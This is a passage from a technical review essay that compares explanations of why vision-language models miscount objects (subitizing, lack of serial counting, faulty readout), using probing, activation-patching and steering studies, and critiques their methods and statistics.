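The overall scores also give no reason to prefer two mechanisms over one. Over 1 to 10 dots, with each count equally common, a single unbiased estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.077 would give the exact answer 76% of the time and have a mean absolute error of 0.25. Che and colleagues report the same two figures for Qwen2.5-VL. At individual counts, the estimator would be right 97% of the time with three dots, 90% with four and 48% with ten. The match is only weak evidence for a single estimator, because one adjustable number was used to fit two averages,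 and the estimator would put 99% of its answers within one of the truth, against a reported 96%. The reported figures don't quite fit each other either, since the mean absolute error would have to be at least 0.28 if 4% of answers missed by two or more.

The internal evidence is more striking. As Qwen2.5-VL processes a picture, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Che and colleagues collected these states for many dot pictures and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar states close together. Pictures with one, two, three and four dots formed four separate clusters. From five dots up, the clusters overlapped, and the overlap increased with the number of dots. The researchers interpreted this pattern as the internal basis of subitizing.

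A t-SNE plot is too unreliable to support that conclusion. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that for any clustered data set, there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters that produces exactly the same plots. This is because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's output. For example, if points are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 10 units apart between clusters, adding 10,000 to each squared distance changes the distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. The clusters are now barely separated, but the plot shows them as clearly as before. The paper also shows that adding a single badly placed point can make real clusters merge in the plot, so the overlap above four is not reliable evidence either.

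The altered data keep the same order of near and far neighbours, so the plot does preserve some information. It is reasonable to think that the nearest neighbours of a state for three dots are mostly other states for three dots, and that this is less true for eight. But a single noisy scale would also produce this pattern. To show a boundary at four, the researchers would need to measure the separation between neighbouring counts in the original data and find that it falls abruptly between four and five.

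### Where the count forms

Clusters show that a model's states differ with number, but not that it uses the difference. To find out which states affect the answer, Che and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They made 100 pairs of dot pictures that differed in number but otherwise kept the same layout. One picture might have three dots and the other five. The procedure for each pair was as follows:

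1. Run the model on the five-dot picture and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the three-dot picture, but at one chosen layer replace the states of some tokens with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "three" to "five".

If it does, the replaced tokens were carrying the count at that layer. The researchers repeated this for different groups of tokens and for each of the 28 layers in the model's language component.

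Before layer 15, replacing the image tokens usually changed the answer. From layer 15 on, this had less and less effect, while replacing the last token of the prompt had more and more, peaking at layer 23. Replacing the words of the question made almost no difference. The information about quantity thus starts out spread over the image tokens and moves to the last token before the answer, mostly between layers 15 and 22. The researchers also converted the intermediate states directly into words. The correct number began to appear among the ten likeliest words between layers 19 and 26, and became the likeliest only in the last two layers.

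In Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5, influence also shifted from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens lost their influence, but the last prompt token didn't gain it. Che and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5's training never fully developed this route, which would fit its poor scores.

This evidence is much stronger than the clusters, because changing the states changed the answer. It shows where the count is represented, but not whether small and large counts are handled differently. The published rates combine all the pairs, and a pair such as three and five straddles the supposed boundary. If changing two dots to three depended on different layers or components from changing eight to nine, that would be evidence of two mechanisms. Che and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They describe one route for counts from 1 to 10, and by their measure counting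 shares over a third of its most important components with general visual questions and mathematical reasoning.

One component does behave differently at low counts, but if it marks a division at all, the division is between one object and several, not at four. When the researchers translated its output into words, the top ten for pictures with a single dot included "unnecessary". For two or more dots the words were mostly numbers, and at higher counts Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" also appeared.

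Che and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on 8,000 simple pictures of 1 to 10 dots or polygons, with a penalty for attention outside the objects. Accuracy rose from 73% to 95% on 1 to 10 dots. It also rose from 35% to 48% on 11 to 20 dots and from 10% to 18% on 21 to 30, although the model had never trained on such numbers. This suggests that counting smaller and larger sets relies at least partly on the same mechanism. The evidence would be stronger if the training pictures had shown no more than four objects.

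Other training has the opposite effect. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to give immediate answers for 6 to 10 objects. It learned the task within that range but fell to 0% accuracy on larger sets. They concluded that it had learned statistical regularities of the training pictures instead of how to count, and that training a model to point to each object first avoids the problem. The immediate-answer model failed just past the largest count in its training pictures, as Pang's model did with Go stones. This is another sign that a break near four could come from training data.

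Che and colleagues call the models' behaviour human-like, but they cite the one-system theory based on limited information to explain human behaviour, and they do not claim that models have two number systems. *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics* (Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi, 2024) presents its version of that theory as an extension of Trick and Pylyshyn's idea, replacing a fixed set of pointers with a continuous resource. Frankland's simulation is also a single system. The researchers who argue most directly that models resemble people therefore rely on theories in which errors on three objects and on thirty can have the same source.

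## The case that models lack step-by-step visual counting

When people can't tell at a glance how many objects there are, they count them one by one. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, argue that vision-language models lack this ability, which would mean they can only estimate large sets. Several of these researchers also worked on Campbell's experiments, and the two accounts fit together, since the binding problem limits how much a model can take in at once and a model that can't count serially has no way around that limit.

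On this view, the models may estimate perfectly well, but estimation is the wrong method for getting exact answers. People who get 30 right do so by counting. To be exactly right on 99% of pictures with 30 objects, the unbiased estimator described earlier would need a Weber fraction of about 0.0065, roughly a seventeenth of the fraction Burr and colleagues measured in people looking at six dots.

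### Why models should fail where people slow down

The argument has five steps:

1. When there are more objects, or the objects are hard to tell apart, people attend to them one at a time. They take longer but stay accurate.
2. A person's response time therefore shows how much serial work a picture requires.
3. A vision-language model works step by step when it writes, but it does not go through the picture itself object by object.
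4. It can therefore deal with objects in sequence only when words can pick out each one, as "the red shape" does if only one shape is red.
5. Models should thus lose accuracy on the pictures that slow people down, and regain some of it when every object has its own description.

Human response times support the first step of the argument, since they rise much faster beyond about four objects. The third step is a claim about what models have learned, because their design does not rule out visual counting. The image tokens stay in the input while a model writes, so the model could in principle attend to a different object with each new word. Budny and colleagues accept that writing a reply is a serial process but argue that models have trouble applying this process to things that are hard to put into words.

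### Counting overlapping and coloured shapes

To test the argument, Budny and colleagues drew irregular shapes with three to five points each. Each picture contained one to eight shapes, either separate or overlapping, and either all the same colour or all different colours. Neighbouring shapes in the overlapping pictures covered 60% to 80% of each other. The team made 100 pictures for every combination of number, layout and colouring, 3,200 in all.

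GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL were prompted to count the objects. Online participants each counted the shapes in 50 pictures drawn from a fifth of the full set, working as quickly and accurately as they could, and earned more for correct answers. At least ten people judged each of these pictures.

As the number of shapes grew, the models became less accurate and people took longer to respond, with a correlation of −0.97 between people's response times and the models' accuracy. The percentages of exact answers show how much overlap and colour affected accuracy. The percentages for eight shapes come from a smaller set of 50 pictures per condition.

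| Shapes | People, 1–8 shapes | Models, 1–8 shapes | People, 8 shapes | Models, 8 shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one colour | 98.7% | 85.0% | 96.9% | 58.5% |
| Separate, all different colours | 98.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Overlapping, one colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 73.5% | 9.5% |
| Overlapping, all different colours | 71.8% | 61.7% | 73.9% | 14.5% |

Overlap lowered the models' accuracy by 41 percentage points when the shapes shared a colour and by 30 when they did not. It also made people slower and less accurate. Giving overlapping shapes different colours raised the models' accuracy by 18 points but did not reliably make people faster or more accurate.

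### Why colour helps the models

Budny and colleagues think different colours help because they let a model list the objects in words and keep track of which ones it has listed, as variety may have done in Campbell's experiment. They argue that if colour had simply made the shapes easier to see, people would have benefited too.

That inference assumes that people and models find it equally hard to tell the shapes apart. Two overlapping shapes of the same colour can merge into a blob, while a red shape on a blue one has a visible edge. People may be able to separate shapes of the same colour by their outlines when an image encoder cannot. Colour would then help the model distinguish the shapes, whether or not it counts them one by one.

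Some of the results fit this alternative better. When the researchers told the models to describe the objects one at a time, accuracy on separate shapes of different colours rose from 91% to 96%, but accuracy on overlapping ones stayed at about 61%. A list should also help most when there are many objects, yet different colours added 16 points for eight separate shapes and only 5 for eight overlapping ones. Listing therefore explains the gain for separate shapes well, but visible edges may account for much of the gain for overlapping ones. Earlier work by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, which Budny and colleagues cite, found that colour made no significant difference for most of the models tested.

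### Slow pictures or merely hard ones

Almost any cause of falling accuracy would produce the correlation of −0.97, so it is weak evidence that models fail where people count. Its reported p-value fits a calculation over only eight points, one for each number of shapes. Two quantities that both change steadily as the number of shapes rises from one to eight will correlate strongly, regardless of what links them.

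The single estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.10 illustrates this. Suppose people need 65 milliseconds for each extra object up to four and 300 milliseconds for each one after that, the midpoints of the ranges that Gosling and colleagues cite. The correlation between those times and the estimator's accuracy is −0.96. The estimator does lack serial counting, as Budny's argument requires, but a model that lost accuracy because its training pictures rarely showed eight objects could produce a similar correlation.

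Budny and colleagues also tested the idea on two tasks that didn't vary the number of objects. In one, people and models picked the odd one out of six geometric figures, and across 37 geometric concepts the models did worse where people were slower (correlation −0.73). In the other, they judged whether two rotated letters were the same or mirror images, and the corresponding correlation was −0.88. These results make it less likely that the pattern is limited to large numbers. But in the geometric task, people's accuracy predicted the models' accuracy just as well as their response times did (correlation 0.75). People tend to make more mistakes on the pictures that slow them down, so the models may simply be failing on hard pictures.

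The best evidence comes from pictures that people count slowly but accurately. With eight separate shapes of one colour, people were right 97% of the time and models 58.5%. Across pictures with one to eight shapes, the models averaged 85%. An unbiased estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.077, the value that also reproduced Qwen2.5-VL's average scores on Che's dots, would be right 58% of the time at eight shapes and 83% across one to eight. A model that counted one by one, with a fixed chance of error at each shape and the same 58.5% accuracy at eight, would average 75%. The comparison is rough because the figures combine four models, but it favours estimation over error-prone counting.

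Results for overlapping shapes are harder to interpret, because overlap makes shapes harder to tell apart as well as to count. Someone who sees two merged shapes as one will get the wrong total however carefully they count. Budny and colleagues describe people as maintaining their accuracy across conditions, yet people miscounted about 30% of the overlapping pictures. When the shapes had different colours, overlap lowered accuracy by 27 points for people and 30 for the models. Models trained to reason before answering matched people on these pictures, at 72%.

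These averages don't show how much people and models differed at eight shapes. People were no less accurate with eight overlapping shapes than with overlapping shapes in general, while the models were almost always wrong. Overlap harms both people and models, but only the models do much worse when there are also many shapes. We would expect this pattern if people can count overlapping shapes one by one and models cannot.

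### Newer models on search and counting

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested two newer ones, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on a counting task that should require inspecting many objects. Each picture held 8, 16 or 32 black letters, one to four of them Ts and the rest Ls. A T and an L are made of the same two strokes, so no single feature makes the Ts stand out, and people have to search for them a few letters at a time.

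Opus 4.8 gave the right number on 96.7% of the pictures and GPT-5.5 on 99.3%. Both used more reasoning tokens when there were more Ts or more letters, and GPT-5.5 used over a thousand per picture on the most crowded displays. This resembles how people trade time for accuracy, which Budny's group found older models did not do. However, the result does not show that the models can count large sets, because no picture contained more than four Ts, even though Wick's summary table describes the result as concerning more than four items.

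Wick's other experiments cast doubt on using response time to infer what a model needs to do. When asked only whether a picture contained a T, GPT-5.5 
used more reasoning tokens on pictures without one as the number of letters grew, from about 80 tokens for four letters to 422 for thirty-two. Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens however many letters there were and was always right, so it evidently needed almost no steps for a search that takes people many.

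Opus 4.8 also failed on a task that people find easy. People notice a tilted bar among vertical ones immediately, so they should have no trouble confirming that there isn't one. On 100 pictures containing only vertical bars, Opus 4.8 wrongly reported a tilted bar 49 times. These tasks test detection rather than counting, but they show that a model can fail at tasks people do quickly and succeed at tasks people do slowly.

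### Building a network that counts by glimpses

If models fail because they lack a process, adding the process to a network should fix the failure. Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, built a small network that examines a picture through a series of glimpses, as people do when they move their eyes. The pictures show one to five copies of a single letter, scattered over an invisible grid of six by six cells. The network works as follows:

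1. A fixed rule chooses 12 points to look at, close to the letters, and makes sure that every letter gets at least one look. People made about 12 eye movements in three seconds when viewing similar pictures.
2. For each glimpse, the network receives the picture with the area around that point magnified. It receives the coordinates of the point as a separate input.
3. A recurrent module, which carries information from one step to the next, combines what the network has seen with where it was looking.
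4. The network uses this information to fill in a 36-cell map of the letters' positions, and a final layer reads the number from the map.

The coordinates prevent double counting. Without them, three glimpses of identical letters could come from three letters, or from two with one seen twice.

Thompson and colleagues trained the glimpse network on the letters B to E and then tested it on F, G, H and J at new brightness levels. Its accuracy was 99.0% on familiar pictures and 97.1% on the new ones. A standard convolutional network, which receives the whole picture at once, fell from 99.9% to 63.0%. When the pictures also contained up to two As that the networks had to ignore, the glimpse network reached 95.5% on the new letters, while the standard one got 25.5%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

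On new pictures with no distracting As, the glimpse network's accuracy fell to 48.0% without the coordinates and to 80.4% without the glimpse contents. A version that received the entire picture at every step reached only 42.9%, so extra processing steps are not enough by themselves.

However, when the researchers trained the standard network to produce the same map of positions, its accuracy on these pictures rose from 63.0% to 90.7% without any glimpses. Much of the improvement therefore came from representing where each letter was, which is closer to individuation than to counting. The glimpses seem to matter more when distracting As are present, because the map helped the standard network little on those pictures and its accuracy reached only 33.6%.

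An experiment with 24 people found a similar effect of distracting letters. Keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen lowered their accuracy by 17 points when they had to ignore some letters, but by only a statistically unreliable 3 points when they could count everything. The network reproduced this pattern only if it still received coordinates for places it attended to without looking directly at them. Step-by-step counting may therefore depend more on shifts of attention than on eye movements.

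The network, unlike the standard one, also mastered small numbers before larger ones during training, as children do. A process that takes in every set glimpse by glimpse can therefore produce an advantage for small sets without a separate system for subitizing.

The network is still far from counting serially as people do. It has only five possible answers, so it can't output "six", and people can subitize most of the numbers in its range. It reads the number from a finished map and does not have to keep a running total. According to Thompson and colleagues' description of their methods, the rule that chooses where to look is also built in, so the network does not have to learn how to visit every object or when to stop.

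### Exact numbers without serial counting

Other networks can identify exact numbers of objects without examining them one by one. Creatore, Sabathiel and Solstad (2021), in *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models*, took two kinds of network in which earlier researchers had found an approximate sense of number, and trained both to recognise exact numbers. One was a deep belief network, which learns by modelling the patterns in its input, and the other was a convolutional network of a kind used to classify natural objects.

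The deep belief network developed units whose activity changed steadily with the number of objects. Its answers followed the pattern of human estimation, even though it was trained on exact numbers. The convolutional network was almost perfectly accurate, and it developed units that each responded to one step, such as from three objects to four. Together these units worked like a thermometer, so with four objects, the units for every step up to four would be on and the unit for the step from four to five would be off.

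Creatore and colleagues attribute both results to parallel pattern recognition. Their convolutional network is therefore a counterexample to the idea that exact answers require serial counting. A model that gives inexact answers for eight objects might do so because it doesn't sharply distinguish seven from eight, rather than because it lacks a procedure for counting the objects one by one.

A thermometer code needs a unit for every transition, so it should fail beyond the largest number it has learned, as Pang's model and Haputhanthri's immediate-answer model did. Counting one by one should still work past that point, because going from 50 to 51 takes the same step as going from 3 to 4. The glimpse network can't be used to test this because it has only five possible answers.

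In *A computational model of learning to count in a multimodal, interactive environment*, Sabathiel, McClelland and Solstad came closer to teaching the counting procedure. They trained a single network-based agent on demonstrations of counting objects that were spread out in space or appeared one after another. The agent also learned a version of a children's task in which an adult asks for a certain number of objects. It had to learn what to do at each step of a count, which the glimpse network's designers had decided in advance.

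## The case that models see the objects but fail to name the number

Some researchers think that when vision-language models miscount, their internal states contain the right quantity and the error arises at the readout, when the model turns that quantity into a number word. Similarly, someone who has learned Spanish number words only up to twenty can count twenty-five chairs correctly but be unable to give the answer in Spanish. If these researchers are right, the largest count a model can name depends much more on which numbers its training paired with pictures than on perception.

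### A model that counts to 49 in pictures and 99 in text

Pang and colleagues make the most direct case for this view, using the small model that counted perfectly up to 49 Go stones and failed from 50. Its image encoder and language component have only two layers each, so the researchers could train it from scratch and control which numbers appeared in its training data.

The pictures showed boards of 19 by 19 points. The model had to count the black stones and ignore the white ones. The numbers of black and white stones differed by up to 30, so the total area covered by stones was a poor guide to the black count. Each stone filled exactly one patch of the picture, so each of the 361 image tokens represented one point on the board.

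In the first phase of training, the model learned to count how often a letter appeared in a string of 361 characters, up to 99 times. In the second, it learned to count stones in pictures, but only up to 49, while it kept practicing on text. It had therefore often answered "75" to questions about letters, but never to questions about pictures.

With text, the model counted correctly up to 99 but failed at 100, so even there it had not learned a general rule for counting. But it could produce the words for all the numbers from 50 to 99 that it failed to give for pictures.

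### The hidden number

The model might have failed because it could no longer tell the stones apart on a crowded board. To check, Pang and colleagues trained a probe that looks at the image encoder's output for one point on the board and decides whether there is a black stone there. They then added up its decisions to get what they call the hidden number:

N_H = Σᵢ *f*(*z*ᵢ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the encoder's output for point *i*, and *f* is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all 361 points. If a board has 75 black stones and the hidden number is also 75, but the model answers 49, then the encoder has made no error and the undercount of 26 comes from the stages after it.

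The researchers trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 black stones, but the hidden number matched the true number on boards with as many as 120. The gap between the hidden number and the model's answer was zero up to 49 and jumped at 50. Probes of the language component's layers were also perfectly accurate, so the information about the stones was not lost in those layers.

Pang and colleagues also trained the model to judge whether a picture and a string of letters contained the same number of items. The training pictures again had at most 49 stones. On pictures with 50 to 99 stones, the model was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 100 stones and above, its accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the model has a sense of quantities it can't name. But a rough estimate is enough to tell 55 stones from 85 letters, so a score of 70% doesn't show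 that the model had exact totals.

### What the model answers above 49

The model's wrong answers clustered at 49, the largest number in its picture training, and at 5 and 6. Sometimes it gave no answer. If it were merely unsure how many stones there were, its wrong answers should scatter around the true number. Pang and colleagues interpret these results as the model falling back on familiar answers because it cannot connect the quantity to the right word.

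The answers of 5 and 6 may have a simpler explanation. This model writes numbers one digit at a time, and the right answer for 50 to 59 stones begins with a 5. In its training on pictures, though, any answer that began with 5 was just 5. If most of the fives came from boards with 50 to 59 stones, the model was giving the correct first digit and then stopping. That would support the readout view, because some information about large quantities would have reached the answer.

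The researchers go further and propose that the model stores visual and textual quantities separately, with nothing to connect them. They found that visual and textual counting depended on entirely different attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) in 73.58% of cases. This is weak evidence of separate stores, because the published settings give the language component only four heads, two in each layer. If each task needed a single head picked at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time.

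### The same tests on Qwen3-VL

Pang and colleagues repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, using boards of 6 by 6 points with up to 20 black stones. They asked the model to write out a check, such as a count for each row, before its final answer. The model's accuracy dropped sharply beyond about five stones and was close to zero by 15. The hidden number differed from the true count by less than 0.1 stones on average, but the gap between the hidden number and the model's answer grew quickly above four stones. Probes stayed over 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language component and declined slightly in the last 20 or so.

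The model's counting on Go boards starts to fail just above four or five, and although this looks like a subitizing limit, it is probably due partly to the white stones or the unfamiliar kind of picture. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026), a smaller version of the same model gave the right count for 91% of plain pictures of one to nine identical shapes.

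The training explanation is also less secure for Qwen3-VL than for Pang's small model, which was never trained on a picture of 50 stones with the answer "50". Qwen3-VL was almost certainly trained on many pictures of six things with the answer "six", since its developers included counting data. If training explains its failure at six stones, those examples must have been too few or too unlike Go boards, and nobody outside the company can check the training data for that.

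### Who does the adding

The main objection to the hidden number is that the probe finds stones one at a time and the researchers add them up. Detecting each stone shows that the encoder has individuated the stones, which is only the first of Pang's three stages, but not that the model has a total. The perfect scores in the language component don't show a total either, because the researchers used the same method on those layers.

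Che and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier probing work. With such simple pictures, they argue, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy at counting even before the model has processed the input. A little algebra shows why. Suppose that every token for a point with a stone is roughly *s*, every token for an empty point is roughly *e*, and a picture has *N* stones on *L* points. The average of all the tokens is then

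average = *e* + (*N*/*L*)(*s* − *e*)

The average moves along a straight line as *N* grows, so a linear probe can recover the number from it even though no part of the model has counted. A linear probe would also work on the raw pixels, because more black stones make the picture darker.

The formula also supports the readout view, since it shows that adding up is not hard for this kind of model. An attention head that attends evenly to the whole image computes exactly this average. The difficulty is precision, because on a board with 361 points, going from 50 stones to 51 shifts the average by only 1/361 of the difference between a stone and an empty point.

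Che and colleagues avoided the problem in their probe by averaging only the tokens on objects. That average would be *s* for both three dots and eight dots, unless the model had added information about the total to those tokens. The probe's accuracy was low in the early layers and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. This is good evidence that a model does some of the adding itself, at least up to ten objects.

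Pang's masking test also bears on the objection. The researchers took one to five black stones that the probe had detected and hid them from the model's attention. If each stone contributes one to the total, hiding three should lower an answer of 40 to 37. The answer fell by exactly the number hidden almost every time for up to three stones, and about three quarters of the time for five. The model therefore counts the stones that the probe detects, and it does the adding itself.

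However, the researchers ran this test only on the small model and only on boards with up to 49 stones, which it already counted perfectly. The test therefore can't show whether the model still forms a total at 75 stones. The model could fail there because it forms a total but has no word for it, or because its adding goes wrong outside the range it was trained on, and the masking results would be the same in either case.

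Work on a newer model leaves the same gap. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) used probes to estimate the amount of each colour in each image token of Qwen3.5-27B and added up the estimates. The totals gave the right dominant colour for 83.3% of objects, while the model's answers were right for 18.0%. The paper attributes the difficulty to the language component, but says its results don't show where in that component the failure occurs.

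### Reading the total from a single state

A probe can avoid the objection by reading the total from the one state that the model uses to produce its answer. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) does this for videos of actions, such as push-ups, repeated 1 to 20 times. Its probe takes the final state of the last prompt token. The model's output layer takes the same state and, like the probe, can only compute weighted sums of it, so the probe is no more powerful than the output layer.

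On real exercise videos, Cosmos-Reason2's answers were off by an average of 3.9 repetitions, and the probe's estimates by 2.5. For videos with 14 to 20 repetitions, the errors were 6.4 and 2.8. The researchers tested the probe on videos from sources not used in its training, and a probe trained with shuffled labels did no better than guessing. Longer videos tend to contain more repetitions, but the probe was still more accurate than the model's answers after the researchers corrected for length.

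The results on their synthetic clips look much stronger but are harder to interpret. Each clip showed one feature changing periodically, such as a disc flashing. Probes came within one of the true number over 91% of the time, and the models' answers did so under 18% of the time. But every clip lasted four seconds, so more flashes also meant faster flashing, and the probes could have detected the speed rather than the number. The models also received only 16 frames per clip, which can show at most eight separate flashes. Yet the probes were as accurate for 14 to 20 repetitions as for one to six, so they must have picked up some other trace of the number. A model's failure to report flashes that were missing from its input isn't evidence of a faulty readout.

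El-Shangiti and colleagues trained single-state probes on still pictures of one to nine objects. At every layer, one probe predicted the true count and another predicted the count the model would state, both from the state of the last text token. The four models were InternVL2 with one and four billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with two and eight billion. Most types of probe scored above 80% on the true count and came close to perfect on the larger Qwen3-VL. The true-count probes were most accurate at earlier layers than the stated-count probes, which peaked near the last layer. This fits the idea that the right number is present before the model forms its answer.

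The researchers also measured how much the two probes relied on the same directions in the model's states, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The overlap was close to zero for two of the four types of probe and higher but still limited for simpler ones. They conclude that the true count and the stated count are misaligned. That conclusion needs a baseline, because two complex probes can use different directions even when they have learned the same task.

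### Steering and asking again

To find out whether these directions affect the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues steered InternVL2-1B, the smallest of the four models. They changed its state at one layer according to

new state = old state + *α* × size × *d*

where *d* is the direction from the stated count to the true count, *size* is the typical size of the values in the old state, and *α* sets the strength. If a picture has seven objects and the model answers "five", *d* points from the probe's direction for five to its direction for seven.

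Steering raised accuracy from about 27% to 46% on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, and by six to eight percentage points on two of the other three sets. Steering in random directions did not help, and very strong steering lowered accuracy.

Steering shows that the probe's directions can influence the answer, which probing alone can't establish. But the researchers had to know the true count to choose *d*. Pushing a model towards "seven" may make it answer "seven" even if it hadn't represented seven objects beforehand, so steering doesn't show that the model had the right total to begin with. Even with this help, the model got more than half of the pictures wrong.

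The correction method does not use the true count once its detector has been trained. A third probe estimates from the model's state whether its answer is wrong. If it flags an error, the researchers tell the model that the answer is definitely wrong and ask for the correct count. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average and by up to 15.6. These are the results for mixed colours and shapes:

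| Model | First answer | Always ask again | Ask again only if the probe flags an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.5% | 23.5% | 31.8% |
| InternVL2-4B | 34.6% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 84.3% | 83.8% |

The largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B, did not depend on the probe, since asking again every time worked slightly better. The probe did matter for InternVL2-1B, which got worse when the researchers always asked again. But on these pictures, asking again fixed only about 9% of its flagged errors, while picking at random from the eight remaining numbers would fix 12.5%. The method is useful in practice, but this model's gain is not evidence that it had the right count available and failed to state it.

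A detector can also succeed without any information about the count itself. Models make more mistakes on crowded pictures, so a detector can do well by flagging all of them. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect that this happened when they trained detectors on the image encoder.

### Where the signal weakens

If the readout were the only problem, the number should be easy to recover from a model's states until the end. Fu and colleagues tested this on seven models with their NumerosityVLM pictures, training linear probes at each stage from the first layer of the image encoder to the last layer of the language component.

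The probes could recover the number early in the image encoder, and by the end of the encoder they did well on both strong and weak models. In the late layers of the language component, the signal stayed clear in the four stronger models (78% correct on average) but faded quickly towards the output in the three weaker ones (21%). The weaker models' information about the number therefore deteriorates before the final step, which is a different problem from having the number and choosing the wrong word.

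Fu and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The early signal is also weaker evidence because they trained the probes on dots of a fixed size rather than on their pictures with a constant total area. An average over the whole picture could therefore reveal the number through area alone, as in the formula for Go stones.

They also looked at how the models' language components represent number words, using sentences such as "The number is 7". In the stronger models, the numbers from 1 to 100 lay almost in order along the main axis of variation, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.64 in the weaker ones. This ordering might make it easier for a model to link number words to quantities. However, the ordering is only loosely related to counting accuracy, since InternVL3-1B had the lowest accuracy of any model despite a correlation of 0.81.

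The adding could also fail because the model has too few layers. *Getting to the Point* (2026) swapped image-token states between pictures with one to nine objects, in models trained to give the number directly. The layer at which the image tokens stopped controlling the answer varied with the number of objects. This suggests that larger counts need more layers, and that beyond some count the model would run out of them. The model would then never compute the total, and better training on number words alone would not fix the problem.

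### Repairing the readout

Retraining only the output layer is a more direct test, because it leaves the model's internal states unchanged. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tried this on five models with pictures of one to nine coloured shapes. Average accuracy rose by 17 points to 78%, with the largest gain, 21 points, for InternVL3. On real photographs the average gain was 4.5 points. Since only the output layer had changed, the internal states must have contained information about number that the original output layer did not use.

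Their work is also a main target of Che's complaint about trivial probes, because they report that probes of the last layer were nearly perfect. The retrained output layers used the same states but scored much lower. One possible reason is that each arrangement of shapes appeared in 24 versions with different colours and forms. Unless the data split kept all versions of an arrangement together, a probe could score well because the same arrangements were in its training data. The researchers retrained the output layers with different objects in different positions, so 78% is the safer estimate of what a better readout can achieve.

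On the photographs, accuracy rose at every count except six, where it fell slightly. On the coloured shapes, it rose at every count, with the largest gains for six, seven and nine objects. A faulty readout seems to reduce these models' accuracy on small sets as well as large ones. The same method could test Pang's explanation for counts above 49. If the small model has a total for 75 stones, retraining its output layer on some of the numbers from 50 to 99 should be enough for it to name them.

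Readout errors can also occur with very small numbers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones, where it usually gave the familiar number instead. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer had favoured the true count. For the seven-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%.

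Zhou and colleagues also took the state of the last prompt token from a run on the edited picture and inserted it into a run on the normal one. This shifted the smaller model towards the edited count only from about layer 21 of 36, and much more from layer 27. The edited count therefore gains influence over the answer in the same late layers where probes increasingly favour the familiar count.

Three is well within the range that people subitize. The model miscounts the legs of a three-legged ostrich because it has a strong prior that ostriches have two, while Pang's small model fails at 50 because it never learned to connect pictures with that number. Both can be failures of readout, and neither gives a reason to expect a change at four.

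## Whether accuracy breaks near four or falls smoothly

If AI models handle small and large sets by different processes, their accuracy should stay high up to about four objects and then drop more suddenly than it would if they made a single noisy estimate for sets of any size. Che and colleagues describe "a striking discontinuity", and Jia and colleagues describe models as near-perfect up to four objects and sharply worse beyond. To judge these descriptions, we need to know how fast accuracy falls when the same process handles every set size.

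### What a single process predicts

The formula given earlier for an unbiased estimator already produces near-perfect small counts followed by a decline. Small counts are near-perfect because each estimate is rounded to the nearest whole number. With a *w* of 0.10 and two objects, the spread of the estimates is 0.2, so an estimate must miss by 0.5, or two and a half spreads, before the answer changes. With ten objects the spread is 1, so a miss of half a spread changes the answer.

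The formula also converts an 80% limit into a Weber fraction. Accuracy is 80% when the half-unit margin that rounding allows equals 1.28 times the spread, so the limit is 0.5/(1.28*w*), or about 0.39/*w*. A limit of 3 corresponds to a *w* of 0.13, and a limit of 150 to a *w* of 0.0026.

Whatever the value of *w*, the number of objects must grow by a factor of 2.9 for accuracy to fall from 95% to 50%, and by a factor of about 5 for it to fall from 80% to 20%. A much steeper fall would be evidence against this kind of estimator.

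A model that counts objects one by one, with a fixed chance ε of miscounting each, would count n objects correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so its accuracy would fall from the first object onward. With a limit of seven, it would be right on 88% of pictures with four objects, while an estimator with the same limit would be right on 98%. Each model uses a single process for all counts, with no change at four.

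### Nine models counting dots

Jia and colleagues gave nine models their dot pictures and asked only for the number of dots. Five models received twelve pictures at each of the eighteen counts from 1 to 60, and the other four received a subset with four pictures per count. Two Gemini models were still accurate at 60 dots, so they also received thirty pictures of 80 to 200 dots.

R80 comes from a curve fitted to accuracy that can never rise as the number of dots grows. If a model scores 75% at seven dots and 92% at eight, for example, the curve gives both counts their average of 83%. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the pictures at each count. The last three columns below give accuracy on images that all nine models saw: 50 pictures of dots, 90 photographs of 2 to 10 objects, and 100 photographs of 8 to 80 objects.

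| Model | R80 (95% interval) | Dots | Photographs, 2–10 | Photographs, 8–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
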